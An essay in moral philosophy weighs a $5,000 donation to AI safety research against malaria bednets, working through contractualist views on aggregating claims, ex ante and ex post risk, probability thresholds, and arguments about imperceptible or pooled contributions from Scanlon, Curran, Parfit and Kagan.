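# One Donor's Contribution or the Whole Field's Effort: How to Judge Giving to AI Safety

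## The donor's choice and the terms of the dispute

AI safety is research and policy work to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity. Donors pay for some of this work, and moral philosophers disagree about how to judge their gifts. One gift changes anyone's risk of dying in such a catastrophe by a tiny amount. All funders and researchers together may change it by much more, and on several moral views the joint effort could pass a test that the single gift fails.

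A donor with $5,000 could buy insecticide-treated bednets (ITNs), which protect children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria, or give the money to an AI safety research group. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), a charity evaluator's summary of a $276 million grant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, provides decent estimates for the nets. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or about one per $4,100, at about $6 for each additional net. At those rates, $5,000 buys about 830 nets and averts about 1.2 deaths.

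No comparable record exists for AI safety, so the arithmetic has to start from an assumption. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, in Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on how to choose between causes, note that people commonly assume efforts against extinction might cut the risk by one basis point, or one in 10,000. Suppose that a billion dollars of AI safety spending buys a cut of that size, and that each dollar buys an equal part of it. (Nobody has measured either thing.) The donor's $5,000 is then one part in 200,000 of the total, and it lowers each living person's risk of death by

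1/10,000 × 1/200,000 = 1/2,000,000,000,

or one in two billion. The field as a whole lowers the same person's risk by 200,000 times as much.

The gift does so little for each person partly because it is a tiny share of a large effort, and partly because that effort benefits everyone alive at once. A net protects the few children who sleep under it, but a donor to AI safety cannot concentrate her share of the reduced risk of catastrophe on anyone. Still, reducing each person's risk by one in two billion saves four lives in expectation across eight billion people, compared with 1.2 for the nets. On these figures, a donor who adds up expected lives would choose AI safety, while a donor who looks at what each beneficiary stands to gain would see almost no benefit from it.

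Everyone in that sum is alive today. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk depends on the vast number of people who might live later if humanity survives, which raises hard questions about whether someone who may never exist can have a claim on anybody. The donor faces the choice whatever one thinks about the moral status of future people. Rethink Priorities treats currently existing people as the simple case. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, is concerned with the far future but uses an example in which a philanthropist's money would protect one hundred million people who are already at risk.

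### Claims, and whether to add them

Contractualism is the moral theory that raises the most problems for the AI safety gift. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person it affects. Someone who lets a stranger drown in a pond to keep his shoes dry acts wrongly because he could not give her a justification she would have to accept. The best-known version is in the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. In Scanlon's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reproduces, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. I cannot reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens me, if every alternative would put a greater burden on someone else.

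It is simpler to talk about claims. A claim is a person's moral reason to be helped, as strong as the difference that the help makes to that person: a child who will die without a medicine has a strong claim to it, and a child with a mild cold has a weak one. (Some authors, Curran among them, say "complaint".)

Scanlon's Transmitter Room has become a standard example of a conflict between many weak claims and a strong one. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm at a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching and that has an hour left to run. His injury would not get worse if they waited. Scanlon concludes that they should free him now.

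Suppose the wait is 10,000 times as bad for Jones as fifteen lost minutes are for a viewer. Someone who adds the viewers' claims together has to leave Jones on the wires if more than 10,000 people are watching, and a World Cup match draws far more than that. Scanlon's contractualist compares Jones with one viewer at a time, so the ratio stays 10,000 to one however many people are watching. In Rethink Priorities' account of the case, Jones can reasonably reject a principle of doing whatever makes things go best, but no viewer can reasonably reject a principle of preventing serious harm to one person when doing so causes minor inconvenience to many.

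Curran gives two reasons from the literature for refusing to add up the viewers' frustrations. First, nobody suffers the sum, so nobody has a claim based on it. Second, weighing small inconveniences against Jones's agony seems disrespectful to him, as if the rescuers had not grasped what he is going through.

Not everybody shares the intuition. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post written during that year's tournament, quoted the passage and joked that it fails as an appeal to common moral conviction. He has a point, since Jones will recover and the viewers do lose something. Readers who hesitate over Jones may find Curran's Late Train easier. A bystander can pull a lever and make a trainload of passengers somewhat late, or leave it alone and let the train kill an unconscious man on the track. It seems wrong to leave the lever alone, however many passengers are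 on the train.

A person who accepts full non-aggregation compares different people's claims one against one and never adds them. They weigh one passenger's claim against that of the man on the track, then the next passenger's, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case from the philosopher John Taurek in which a lifeguard can reach either five swimmers on one rock or a lone swimmer on another before the tide drowns them. Each of the six has the same claim, so every comparison ends in a tie and the lifeguard, it seems, should toss a coin. Most people disagree and think she should save the five.

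Partial aggregation is a compromise that adds the claims of different people only when each claim is strong enough, compared with the strongest rival claim, to be relevant. Curran's example is a choice between saving ten people from quadriplegia and saving one from death. Quadriplegia is bad enough to be relevant to death, so the ten claims together may win. A papercut is not, so no number of papercuts could outweigh a death. The literature has no agreed figure for how strong a claim must be, and Curran remarks that it contains little explicit discussion of how to test for relevance.

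In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper for a colloquium at New York University, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier ban on adding up different people's claims a mistake. He now thinks that if the lone swimmer objects to a rule of saving the larger group, he must consider the reasons of all five people on the other rock. One of those reasons balances his own, and the other four make his objection unreasonable.

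On the new account, Jones should still be helped, but now because the viewers' enjoyment is not relevant to a decision about a man in great pain. The same lost minutes are relevant when the station schedules routine maintenance, and then the number of viewers matters. So relevance depends on the kind of decision and the relationship between the people involved, as well as the size of the harm. Scanlon says he has no general account of relevance, so he gives a donor a better way to ask whether eight billion claims of one in two billion are relevant to a child's claim to a net, but no formula for answering.

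### Claims when nothing is certain

Jones will certainly be in pain unless someone frees him, whereas the donor can only change the chance that people are harmed. Contractualists disagree about how strong a person's claim to help is in cases like the donor's.

The strength of an ex ante claim is how much an act improves a given person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. GiveWell puts yearly malaria mortality among Congolese children under five at 0.88 per cent, so a net that removed an average child's whole risk would give that child a claim to a little under one percentage point of survival a year. An ex post claim belongs to whoever turns out to be harmed, and one discounts it by how much the act changes the probability of that harm. If the donor's 830 nets avert 1.2 deaths on average, and the deaths are independent, there is about a 70 per cent chance that some child would die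 without them. Nobody can name that child, who nonetheless has a claim against death at about 70 per cent of full strength. Curran explains the difference by how one picks people out, which is ex ante by a name or number that stays with the same person whatever happens, and ex post by a description such as "the person who would die if not treated".

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that a vaccine spares each of a million people a week of illness but gives each of them an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. If that risk is worth taking to avoid a week in bed, everyone's prospects improve, so nobody has an ex ante claim against the programme. Yet there is a 63 per cent chance that it kills at least one person, and a claim against death, even discounted to 63 per cent, is far stronger than a claim against a week of illness. Rethink Priorities, following the philosopher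 Johann Frick, uses vaccination as a reason to prefer the ex ante measure. But Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that this measure gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are, and proposes counting both the harms that come about and the risks that people have to live under.

The disagreement narrows for a catastrophe that would kill either everybody or nobody, because each person's chance of being killed then equals the chance that anyone is killed. Curran's case against gifts like the AI safety donation draws on this feature of the risk, whichever measure is used.

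### Ignoring what is very unlikely

A separate objection is that the probability itself may be too small to count. On some views, a person making a decision should ignore any possible outcome whose probability falls below a certain level, called a probability threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a one-in-ten-million chance of saving a billion lives counts for nothing, although in expectation it is worth a hundred lives. Such a rule is appealing because it keeps tiny chances of enormous stakes from determining every decision.

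A contractualist and someone who ignores chances below some threshold may both turn down the AI safety gift, but for different reasons. The contractualist turns it down because a child in the Congo has a much stronger claim to the money. If neither the child nor anyone else had a strong claim, even a one-in-two-billion improvement might deserve the $5,000. The person with the threshold would dismiss so small a chance regardless of who else needed the money. A contractualist may want a threshold too. Rethink Priorities suggests that contractualists have their own reason to dismiss sufficiently improbable harms, because it would sound strained to tell a child with malaria that the money went to a marginal change in an already tiny probability. But that threshold would be an addition to the comparison of claims and does not follow from it.

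This matters because pooling, or judging a contribution by the effect of the joint effort it belongs to, affects the two objections differently. If the threshold stays at one in a million, the donor's own one in two billion falls far below it, but the field's one in 10,000 is a hundred times the threshold, so pooling changes the answer from no to yes. For the contractualist, pooling makes each living person's claim 200,000 times stronger, but the result is still only about one eighty-eighth of a young Congolese child's yearly malaria risk. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as relevant, and perhaps also on whether donors who buy nets may pool their efforts too.

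### The gift, the set of gifts or the principle

When the donor asks whether she may give the $5,000 to AI safety, should she judge her gift, the whole set of gifts and work it belongs to, or the principle she acts on in giving?

The case for judging the donor's gift by itself is that the gift is what she decides. Given what everyone else does, the difference it makes is one in two billion for each person, and the rest of the field's work will go ahead whether or not she gives. If the mother of a child without a bed net asked her to justify her choice, it would be odd to cite what other people's money had achieved.

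The case for judging the set of contributions together is that no one's protection comes from a single gift. If AI safety succeeds at all, a living person benefits from the whole reduction in risk, though each contributor can say that her own part was negligible. If every contribution fails the test, so does a joint effort that everyone has strong reason to want. But a donor chooses only whether to add to the set, and its effect will be nearly the same either way.

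Scanlon himself judges the principle, and his argument for doing so bears directly on small contributions. He quotes Derek Parfit's point that one act of pollution may take less than ten cents, or less than a minute of life, from each of many people and seem not to matter, but the small effects add up when many people act this way. Because they add up for each person, she has reason to reject a principle that permits such acts, even though no single act gives her much to complain of. Burdens can also add up for the people who must follow a principle. Rescuing one child from a pond is a small burden, but a duty to rescue may be a heavy one for someone who walks every day past a pond where children play unsupervised.

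The principle and the set raise different questions, and "what if everybody did that?" does not settle both. Scanlon warns against confusing them with the example of driving through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning. If everyone did it there would be a traffic jam, but no harm would come if everyone accepted convenience as reason enough to do it, since few people would find it convenient. Similarly, what AI safety contributors achieve together is a separate question from what would happen if all donors accepted this donor's reasons for choosing between nets and research.

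Scanlon says he had previously missed that most cases in which many small effects add up depend on an established norm. Where people already follow a rule against some pollutant, a person does wrong by breaking it, however small the effect of the one act. Where no rule exists, he thinks people owe some effort towards establishing one, and that quietly doing their bit is not enough. There is no settled norm for how much each donor should give to reduce the risk of catastrophe. So a donor who judges by principles might conclude that she owes something other than the $5,000, such as public support for an arrangement under which many people give.

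## The single donation under contractualist tests

Arthur, a philanthropist, has enough money for one of two projects. He can treat ten patients who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it, or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them within their lifetimes, and his donation would cut the risk to five in ten million. Curran calls this case Catastrophic Risk and uses it to argue that anyone sceptical about adding up different people's claims must turn the research down.

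On expected lives the research wins easily. It lowers each person's risk by five in ten million, which is one in two million, and

100,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 50,

so Arthur would save fifty lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment. The people in the case are already alive, so it also fits the donor with $5,000. Arthur's gift is much more powerful than hers. It halves a whole country's risk, and it does a thousand times as much for each beneficiary as her one in two billion.

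### What each person stands to gain

Curran starts with ex ante claims and full non-aggregation. Her argument runs:

1. A person's claim on Arthur is as strong as the improvement his money would make to her prospects.
2. The treatment takes each patient from certain death to almost certain survival.
3. The research improves each citizen's chance of survival by one in two million.
4. Arthur must compare the claims one against one and satisfy the strongest.

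So Arthur must pay for the treatment. Curran concludes that funding the research would be wrong, which is a stronger claim than that Arthur has no duty to fund it.

Each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as any citizen's. The gap is about as wide for the donor with $5,000. GiveWell's figures for the Congo are $4,100 for each death averted and $6 for each net, so it takes about 680 nets to avert one death. If one child gets all the benefit of a net, her chance of survival rises by one in 680 on average. That is about three million times the increase that the AI safety gift gives each living person. The child's claim is much weaker than that of each of Arthur's patients, but each living person's claim to the AI safety gift is also much weaker than each citizen's claim.

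Someone who accepts partial aggregation could still choose the research if the weak claims were relevant, because 100 million of them would outweigh ten strong ones. Curran finds that implausible because she thinks the two reasons for not adding up the passengers' lateness in Late Train also apply here. No one experiences the sum of 100 million tiny changes in prospects, and weighing those changes against a dying patient's claim seems to trivialize what the patient stands to lose.

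She also relies on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's account of relevance. People may care more about their own lives than about strangers' lives, but only up to a point. Nobody has to give up her life for a stranger, but it would be wrong to let the stranger die to avoid a sore throat. Someone who claims help may be taking it from somebody else, so Voorhoeve counts her claim only if she has enough at stake to excuse that.

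Curran turns this into the Sacrifice Test, under which a claim to avoid x is relevant to a rival claim to avoid y only if a person could permissibly let someone else suffer y in order to avoid x herself. A claim that passes the test might still be irrelevant for some other reason.

To apply the test to risks, Curran describes a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Nobody else is around, and the child will probably suffocate if he does nothing. The road is fairly dangerous and he can't see far along it, so if he crosses there is a very small chance that he will be hit and killed. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry must cross. If so, a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death fails the test against a claim to avoid a large one, and the 100 million claims are as irrelevant to the ten as headaches would be.

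Some people have told Curran that they react differently to a more abstract version, in which the rescuer must enter a lottery with a small chance of death. She isn't sure that she shares the reaction, and she gives more weight to how people treat risk in everyday life. That seems fair for odds like Arthur's, since it would be hard to defend someone who let a child choke rather than enter a lottery with a one-in-two-million chance of death.

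A better objection is that the test is applied to one claimant at a time. Suppose the only way to save the ten patients was for all 100 million citizens to cross Harry's road, at a risk of one in two million each. About fifty would die. No citizen could excuse herself by pointing to her own risk, yet it would be odd to organise a rescue that killed fifty people to save ten. Curran answers that the fifty deaths don't appear in anybody's ex ante claim. They do appear in claims measured ex post.

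### Everyone dies or no one does

*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes a case where a risk spread over several people produces a full-strength ex post claim, because one of them is certain to die without help. Five doses of a medicine could either cure Bernard, who has a deadly disease, or protect five healthy people, exactly one of whom will otherwise develop it. Ex ante, each of the five has a claim only a fifth as strong as Bernard's, but ex post, whoever would have fallen ill has the same claim against death as Bernard.

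This seems to favour Arthur's research. Curran considers a variant, Catastrophic Risk (independent), in which each of the 100 million people faces a separate one-in-a-million risk of an AI-related death. About a hundred people would die without the research and about fifty with it. Strictly, she says, there are 100 million claims against death, each discounted at a slightly different rate, but it is simpler to treat them as fifty claims. Someone who thinks that numbers count between equal claims should then fund the research, because fifty claims against death outweigh ten.

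But an AI catastrophe isn't a collection of separate accidents. If it kills one citizen it will probably kill most of them, and if it doesn't happen it kills nobody. Curran points out that there is no possible outcome in which a hundred people die, or fifty. The expected number of lives saved is the same in both versions of the case, and almost everything else is different:

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
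|---|---|---|
| Lives saved in expectation | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the gift saves nobody | Less than one in a billion billion | 99.99995% |
| What the gift does if it saves anyone | Saves about fifty people | Saves all 100 million |
| Ex post claims for the research | About fifty, near full strength | 100 million, each at one two-millionth of full strength |

When people share a risk, their ex post claims are as weak as their ex ante ones. If claims cannot be aggregated at all, each of the ten patients has the stronger claim in every comparison.

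Under partial aggregation, the answer again depends on whether the weak claims are relevant. Curran asks what Arthur could say to the patients. If the risks were separate, he could say that he let them die because he expected fifty other people to die otherwise. With a shared risk he can't say that, since he is almost certain that treating them would not have led to anyone's death. Nor does he expect any real person to suffer the harm that the 100 million claims add up to. The Sacrifice Test gives the same answer as before. I could not refuse to save someone on the ground that saving him would raise my chance of dying in a disaster by five in ten million.

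Arthur can tell the patients that he bought a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million people, and anyone who maximises expected lives will think that's a good enough reason. Curran replies that expected numbers matter morally only as far as they track what we expect to happen. In the shared case they don't track it at all, because Arthur expects to save nobody.

I think this is the central issue, and it isn't obvious that she is right. Her view gives a disaster that would kill a whole country less weight than the same expected number of scattered deaths, and many people's instincts are the opposite. But a donor who follows the expected numbers has to accept almost certainly letting ten people die for nothing.

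### Bigger risks, and the order of discounting

One of the two objections Curran answers is that Arthur's country faces a very small risk before he gives, while the risks that worry most donors may be much larger. She replies that the claims are weak because the gift reduces the risk by so little, whatever its initial size. If the country's risk were 20 per cent and Arthur's gift cut it to 19.99995 per cent, each citizen's risk would still fall by one in two million.

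She allows that some gifts to the future, such as money left in trust, may be reliable enough for the argument not to apply to them. She also leaves open whether people who face a large antecedent risk, and so are badly off in expectation, have stronger claims under a view that gives extra weight to the claims of the badly off.

Curran's reply is arithmetically correct, but her explanation fits some donors better than others. She says long-term interventions achieve small reductions in risk because nobody can steer the far future with much certainty. The donor with $5,000 may be worried about the next twenty years, and her reduction is tiny mainly because her gift is a tiny share of the spending. The antecedent risk also limits the reduction anyone could achieve. Nobody in Arthur's country could have a claim stronger than one in a million, whoever contributed, whereas a 20 per cent risk leaves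 room for a much stronger claim.

The other objection, which Curran credits to Kacper Kowalczyk, is about the order of the steps. She discounts each ex post claim by its improbability and then asks whether it is relevant. Suppose Arthur asks about relevance first. The citizens' and patients' claims are all claims against death, so they are relevant to each other. He then adds up the 100 million claims, discounts them, gets the equivalent of fifty deaths, and funds the research.

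Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but pass over a remote island with one inhabitant, who would face a tiny risk of a plane falling on him. Most people would allow the flights. But if we judge which claims are relevant before discounting them by their probability, we have to compare the travellers' convenience with an undiscounted death, to which it is irrelevant. It would then be wrong to impose any risk of death, however small, for the sake of a lesser benefit.

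This is a good reason to discount first when the two sides face different kinds of harm, but a weaker one when both face death, as in Arthur's case. Someone could discount first on the island and treat any chance of death as relevant to any other chance of death. That rule looks ad hoc, but a version of it appears below in defence of bednets.

### One donor's programme of projects

If Curran is right about Arthur, her reasoning may also rule out ordinary precautions. She raises this problem in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* with the example of a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either make the city safe or pay for an expensive treatment that will save one man, Donald. Making the city safe would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but it would almost certainly save nobody. It seems that a government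 should be allowed to deal with the volcano, and Curran agrees that a contractualist would find this hard to deny.

She answers by judging a programme of projects together. She compares a single project to one ticket in a lottery of N tickets. The winning ticket saves 100,000 people, but buying any ticket means giving up saving one life. The holder of one ticket doesn't expect to save anybody. But an agent who buys a ticket in each of many such lotteries, and gives up saving one life each time, may reasonably expect one of the tickets to win. The ex post claims in favour of buying all the tickets are then close to full strength, although the claims in favour of buying any one ticket are weak.

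Curran gives no figures for the volcano, but they are easy to supply. Each project has a one-in-2,000 chance of saving a city, so a government would need about 1,400 unrelated projects for an even chance of saving at least one, and about 2,400 for a 70 per cent chance. A country that deals with floods, earthquakes and eruptions over many decades might run that many. If each project had Arthur's chance of one in two million, an even chance would take about 1.4 million projects. Curran doubts that anyone could run such a programme against catastrophic risks, and on these numbers she is surely right.

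One difficulty she sees with judging programmes is that a 70 per cent chance of saving lives leaves a claim 30 per cent short of full strength, so full non-aggregation would reject a programme that most people would accept. Partial aggregation handles this better, because a claim at 70 per cent strength is plausibly relevant to one at full strength.

The other difficulty is that a useless project can pass by being grouped with useful ones. Suppose a set of projects is justified because together they will probably save lives. If we add a project that does nothing, the larger set will probably save lives too, so it also passes, provided that the extra project does no harm and uses no money that people with comparable claims need. A donor who defends her gift as part of a larger effort faces the same difficulty, since her gift might add nothing and still pass.

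Because of these problems, Curran also offers a defence of individual projects. Earthquake-resistant construction is effective, and its chance of saving lives in a given year is low only because earthquakes are rare. Over a long enough period, an earthquake becomes likely, and so does the benefit. She thinks work against far-future catastrophes is different, because extending the period doesn't make anyone more confident that the work has any effect.

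In the chapter, one agent holds all the tickets, and Curran doesn't discuss many donors acting together. In a footnote, she mentions a version in which the agent buys many tickets in the same lottery, such as a series of projects against floods in one town. AI safety resembles that version, except that thousands of people hold the tickets. Curran doesn't address whether one of them may count the tickets that others hold.

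Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, also considers a single philanthropist who can fund either malaria nets or researchers working on AI alignment. Moreno concludes that Taurek's position that numbers never count probably does not support a focus on the far future, partly because each intervention is so unlikely to make a difference.

### From Jones to bednets in three steps

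Rethink Priorities argues for a similar verdict for a comparison that includes real bednets, those from the Against Malaria Foundation (the AMF of the essay's title). The authors use ex ante claims, partly because they find that measure more plausible and partly because Curran had already argued the case ex post.

They first argue that contractualists should prevent a few grave harms that would otherwise be certain, rather than any number of comparatively tiny ones. They take this from Transmitter Room and add that the donor's case is easier. Freeing Jones means causing the viewers to miss part of the match, which is harder to justify than failing to prevent a small loss. If the rescuers should free Jones anyway, then a donor, who would cause neither kind of harm, should certainly prevent a grave harm rather than small ones.

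The authors allow the number of people to matter when the harms are close in size. If the choice is between Nora's death and one stranger's permanent paraplegia, the rescuer should save Nora. If there are two strangers, the second could complain if the rescuer ignored his presence, so perhaps the rescuer should hold a lottery weighted towards Nora. Each further stranger moves the right response closer to saving the group, until that is the only acceptable choice.

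The second step extends this from harms to chances of harm. In the case Different Probabilities, Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1 per cent chance each. Someone can remove either Amy's risk or the risks of all 200. Removing the 200 risks saves two lives in expectation, and removing Amy's saves half a life. The authors think Amy's claim probably still wins, because her 50 per cent risk compares to each 1 per cent risk roughly as Jones's shocks compare to a viewer's frustration. But they would let 1,000 people with a 49 per cent risk each outweigh one person with a 50 per cent risk.

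Many readers will hesitate to put Amy first. Her claim is only fifty times as strong as each of the others, a much smaller gap than the one between Jones and a football fan. If the 200 risks are independent, there is also an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 dies within the hour, so the ex post measure favours helping them. But the argument doesn't depend on this case. The claim of a child who gets a net is millions of times as strong as that of a beneficiary of one AI safety gift, and a reader who would help the 200 could still think that gap too wide for numbers to outweigh.

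The third step is factual. A donation to AMF lowers several people's chances of dying of malaria, while a donation against extinction lowers many more people's chances of dying by a comparatively tiny amount. The authors admit that donating to AMF is less direct than handing nets to people who would otherwise certainly die. It is more like giving nets to people picked at random from a region, so the reduction for each possible beneficiary may be fairly small. They think it is still much larger than anything the other donation can offer.

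Readers of the Rethink Priorities essay replied that this admission may also undermine the case for nets. If a net raises a child's chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points, her ex ante claim is far weaker than that of an identified patient who will certainly die without an expensive treatment. If claims are compared one against one, the patient should get the money, whatever the treatment costs and however many children the nets would save. One reader imagined two missiles, one that will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and one that will kill 1,000 unknown people somewhere in the world's large cities. Bob has the strongest ex ante claim, so the only interceptor should go to him, which seems plainly wrong.

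Fischer called this problem bad but not a dealbreaker, saying that every moral theory has horrible implications somewhere. He also endorsed a reader's suggestion that any chance of death, however small, could be relevant to any other. Many gains of 0.3 percentage points could then add up and outweigh one certain death, which would again favor the nets. But the donor could also add up eight billion chances of one in two billion, and AI safety would again beat the nets on expected lives. A contractualist who wants nets to beat both the expensive patient and AI safety needs a line somewhere between 0.3 percentage points and one in two billion, and a reason for putting it there.

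### From "you" to "efforts"

The authors also consider the objection that AI may pose a far higher risk than asteroids, and that people may be able to do more about it. They concede that if the probability of extinction is high enough, and the donor can make a large enough difference, then work on AI risk clearly beats work on global poverty, even for a contractualist.

They then give their reasons for doubting that most people should think these conditions hold. The catastrophe would have to come soon enough to affect people alive now. Estimates of its probability vary widely, and many are low. The commonly assumed reduction in that probability, one in 10,000, would still mean heavily discounting the benefit of avoiding death.

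The essay asks what happens if "you" make a substantial donation, and its third step compares the effects of two such donations. But the one in 10,000 figure is the assumed effect of "efforts to reduce the risk of extinction", and the essay names no donor or budget for them. It makes sense only for a large programme, because a $5,000 gift with the same effect would save 800,000 of the eight billion people alive in expectation, at less than a cent each.

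It also isn't quite clear what the one in 10,000 is a fraction of. The authors cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for an asteroid that causes extinction and one in 30 for the worst man-made threat apart from AI, and then speak of "multiplying through". That suggests reducing the existing risk by one part in 10,000, which for the one-in-30 threat is a reduction of one in 300,000. If the figure is instead an absolute reduction, it would be a hundred times the entire asteroid risk. On either reading, one ordinary gift could not reduce the risk by that much.

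The slip does not weaken the verdict in favour of nets, and it even favours the other side. If a whole programme's effect on each person is too small to compete, so is the effect of any single gift to it. The slip matters more for the concession. Suppose a billion dollars could turn certain extinction into certain survival, the most any programme could achieve. The $5,000 donor's proportional share would then be one in 200,000 for each person, about 290 times less than the one in 680 that a net gives a child. So if donors must judge their gifts singly, and each dollar has an equal effect, no estimate of AI risk could make her gift the stronger one. The concession can apply only to someone who gives vastly more, or to donors whose gifts count together.

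Michael St Jules, a reader of the essay, supposed that up to $100,000 spent on nets and medicine could remove a 1 per cent risk of death from one especially vulnerable person. The same money would pay at most two people to work on catastrophic risk for a year, and it's hard to see how they could lower anyone's risk by that much. The comparison would be the same for the next $100,000 and the $100,000 after that.

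St Jules then treated $100 million a year as a single amount, which was roughly what the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was giving to charities that GiveWell recommends. More money buys nets for more people, but each person's benefit is still at most the same percentage point. Money spent on preventing catastrophe all goes towards lowering the same risk for the same people, and St Jules thought that many of those worried about AI would expect $100 million to lower it by more than a point. The result therefore depends on how much giving one counts as a single act.

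He didn't think this settled the matter for AI safety. Someone with a weak immune system might have a 15 per cent risk of dying of malaria in a place with 300 cases a year for every 1,000 people, if half of such infections were fatal. Few people who work on extinction risk believe that they could reduce it by 15 percentage points, even with Open Philanthropy's whole endowment.

Fischer replied that this was "the right place to press", since these are the probabilities that matter. He said he was fairly pessimistic about anyone's ability to reduce AI risk, and that work meant to reduce it might sometimes increase it, so even mild risk aversion would favour the nets. He did not say whether a donor should use the $100,000 or the $100 million in the comparison.

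## Imperceptible effects and improbable effects

A donor who says her $5,000 would do next to nothing for AI safety could mean any of four things. The gift might have an effect too small for anyone to notice. Perhaps it has a small chance of a large effect but will almost certainly have none, like a vote in an election. The result might come about whether or not she gives, as when five people turn up for a rescue that needs four. Or the result might depend on many other people doing their part, so that her money is wasted if they don't.

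In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks illustrates this dependence on others with three nurses. Each has a different medicine for the same patient, who will die unless she gets all three. Once two nurses have given theirs, the third decides whether she lives. If he doesn't know what the other two will do, and thinks each independently has an even chance of giving their medicine, he can expect his own to raise her chance of survival from zero to one in four.

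In each situation someone could say "it makes no difference whether I do it", but the right response varies. The fifth rescuer should probably help somebody else. The nurse should give the medicine unless he is sure that a colleague won't. The voter and the person with the drop of water are harder to advise. Julia Nefsky, a philosopher who doubts that appeals to expected value can justify such contributions, treats their problems as separate. The voter has an extremely small chance of making a difference, while the person with the drop of water has a chance of making only a very tiny difference. Richard Yetter Chappell disagrees with her and discusses the distinction in a blog post, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020).

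### Beans, drops and switches

In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village and each eating one villager's lunch. By the next week they have begun to worry about the harm they do. Each lunch is a bowl of a hundred beans, and nobody can notice a difference of one bean, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can say that he did no one any noticeable harm.

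Glover wanted to make the bandits' excuse look ridiculous. He thought that if it takes a hundred acts to produce a noticeable harm, each person who acts causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit therefore causes a hundredth of a hundred lost lunches, or one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

Glover's paper inspired Derek Parfit's treatment of imperceptible effects in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as Budolfson notes in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018). In Parfit's Drops of Water, wounded men lie in the desert in agonising thirst, and an equal number of people nearby have a pint of water each. They can't reach the men, but they can pour their pints into a cart that will share the water out equally. Nefsky's version has ten thousand people in each group, so one pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, or about a drop. It's hard to believe one drop could ease anybody's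 thirst, so nobody seems to have a reason to pour in her pint. But if nobody does, the men get no water.

Parfit's Harmless Torturers applies the same reasoning to harm. A thousand torturers each used to turn up the current on their own victim a thousand times, in steps too small to feel, until he was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button once, which raises the current by one step for all thousand victims. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

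Parfit used these cases to argue that an act can be right or wrong because of effects that nobody could notice. He also thought an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

A donor might extend Glover's hundredths and claim a two-hundred-thousandth of whatever a billion dollars of AI safety work achieves. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects this way of assigning credit with an example he traces to Parfit. Five people together save twenty-five lives, although four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person was right to join even if that meant leaving someone else to die. But she added nothing to the rescue and could have saved a twenty-sixth person.

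### Hidden thresholds

Kagan's own answer relies only on marginal effects, meaning the difference one person's act makes given what everyone else does. He is defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Consequentialists want to condemn the bandits and the torturers because of the bad results, which is awkward if no individual act makes the results worse.

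His main example is buying a chicken from a supermarket. The butcher doesn't phone the farm after every sale, but when about 25 birds have gone he orders another crate of 25. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference to an order, and if she does, 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm. The expected effect of her purchase is

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

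If one purchase in N triggers an order of N birds, each purchase adds one bird on average, whether the crate holds 25 birds or 10,000.

Kagan says that, strictly speaking, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not the customer's place in the queue. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. If 67 do, no single customer could have, because the butcher orders two crates whether he sells 66 birds or 67. Kagan accepts that a customer who somehow knew the total would be 67 would do no harm by buying a chicken.

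The sum also works when harm comes in many steps of different sizes, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in a passage that Budolfson quotes. Let H(k) be the harm done when k people act. The harm that N people do together is the sum of what each one adds:

H(N) − H(0) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(N) − H(N − 1)]

If a person is equally likely to occupy any of the N places in this sum, the expected effect of her act is the average of the N terms, [H(N) − H(0)]/N. This average is the same whether one term contains all the harm or every term contains a little.

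In Harmless Torturers, no single step of the current seems to do any harm, since nobody can feel it. Kagan denies that such a case is possible. He simplifies it to one victim and a thousand switches. With every switch off, the victim says he isn't in pain. If no switch ever made a difference to how he felt, he would have to say the same after each one, even the thousandth, when he is in agony. So his answer must change somewhere, if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one, and the switch that changes it makes a difference to his pain. Kagan concludes that harms of this kind always involve thresholds, so the butcher's arithmetic covers them too.

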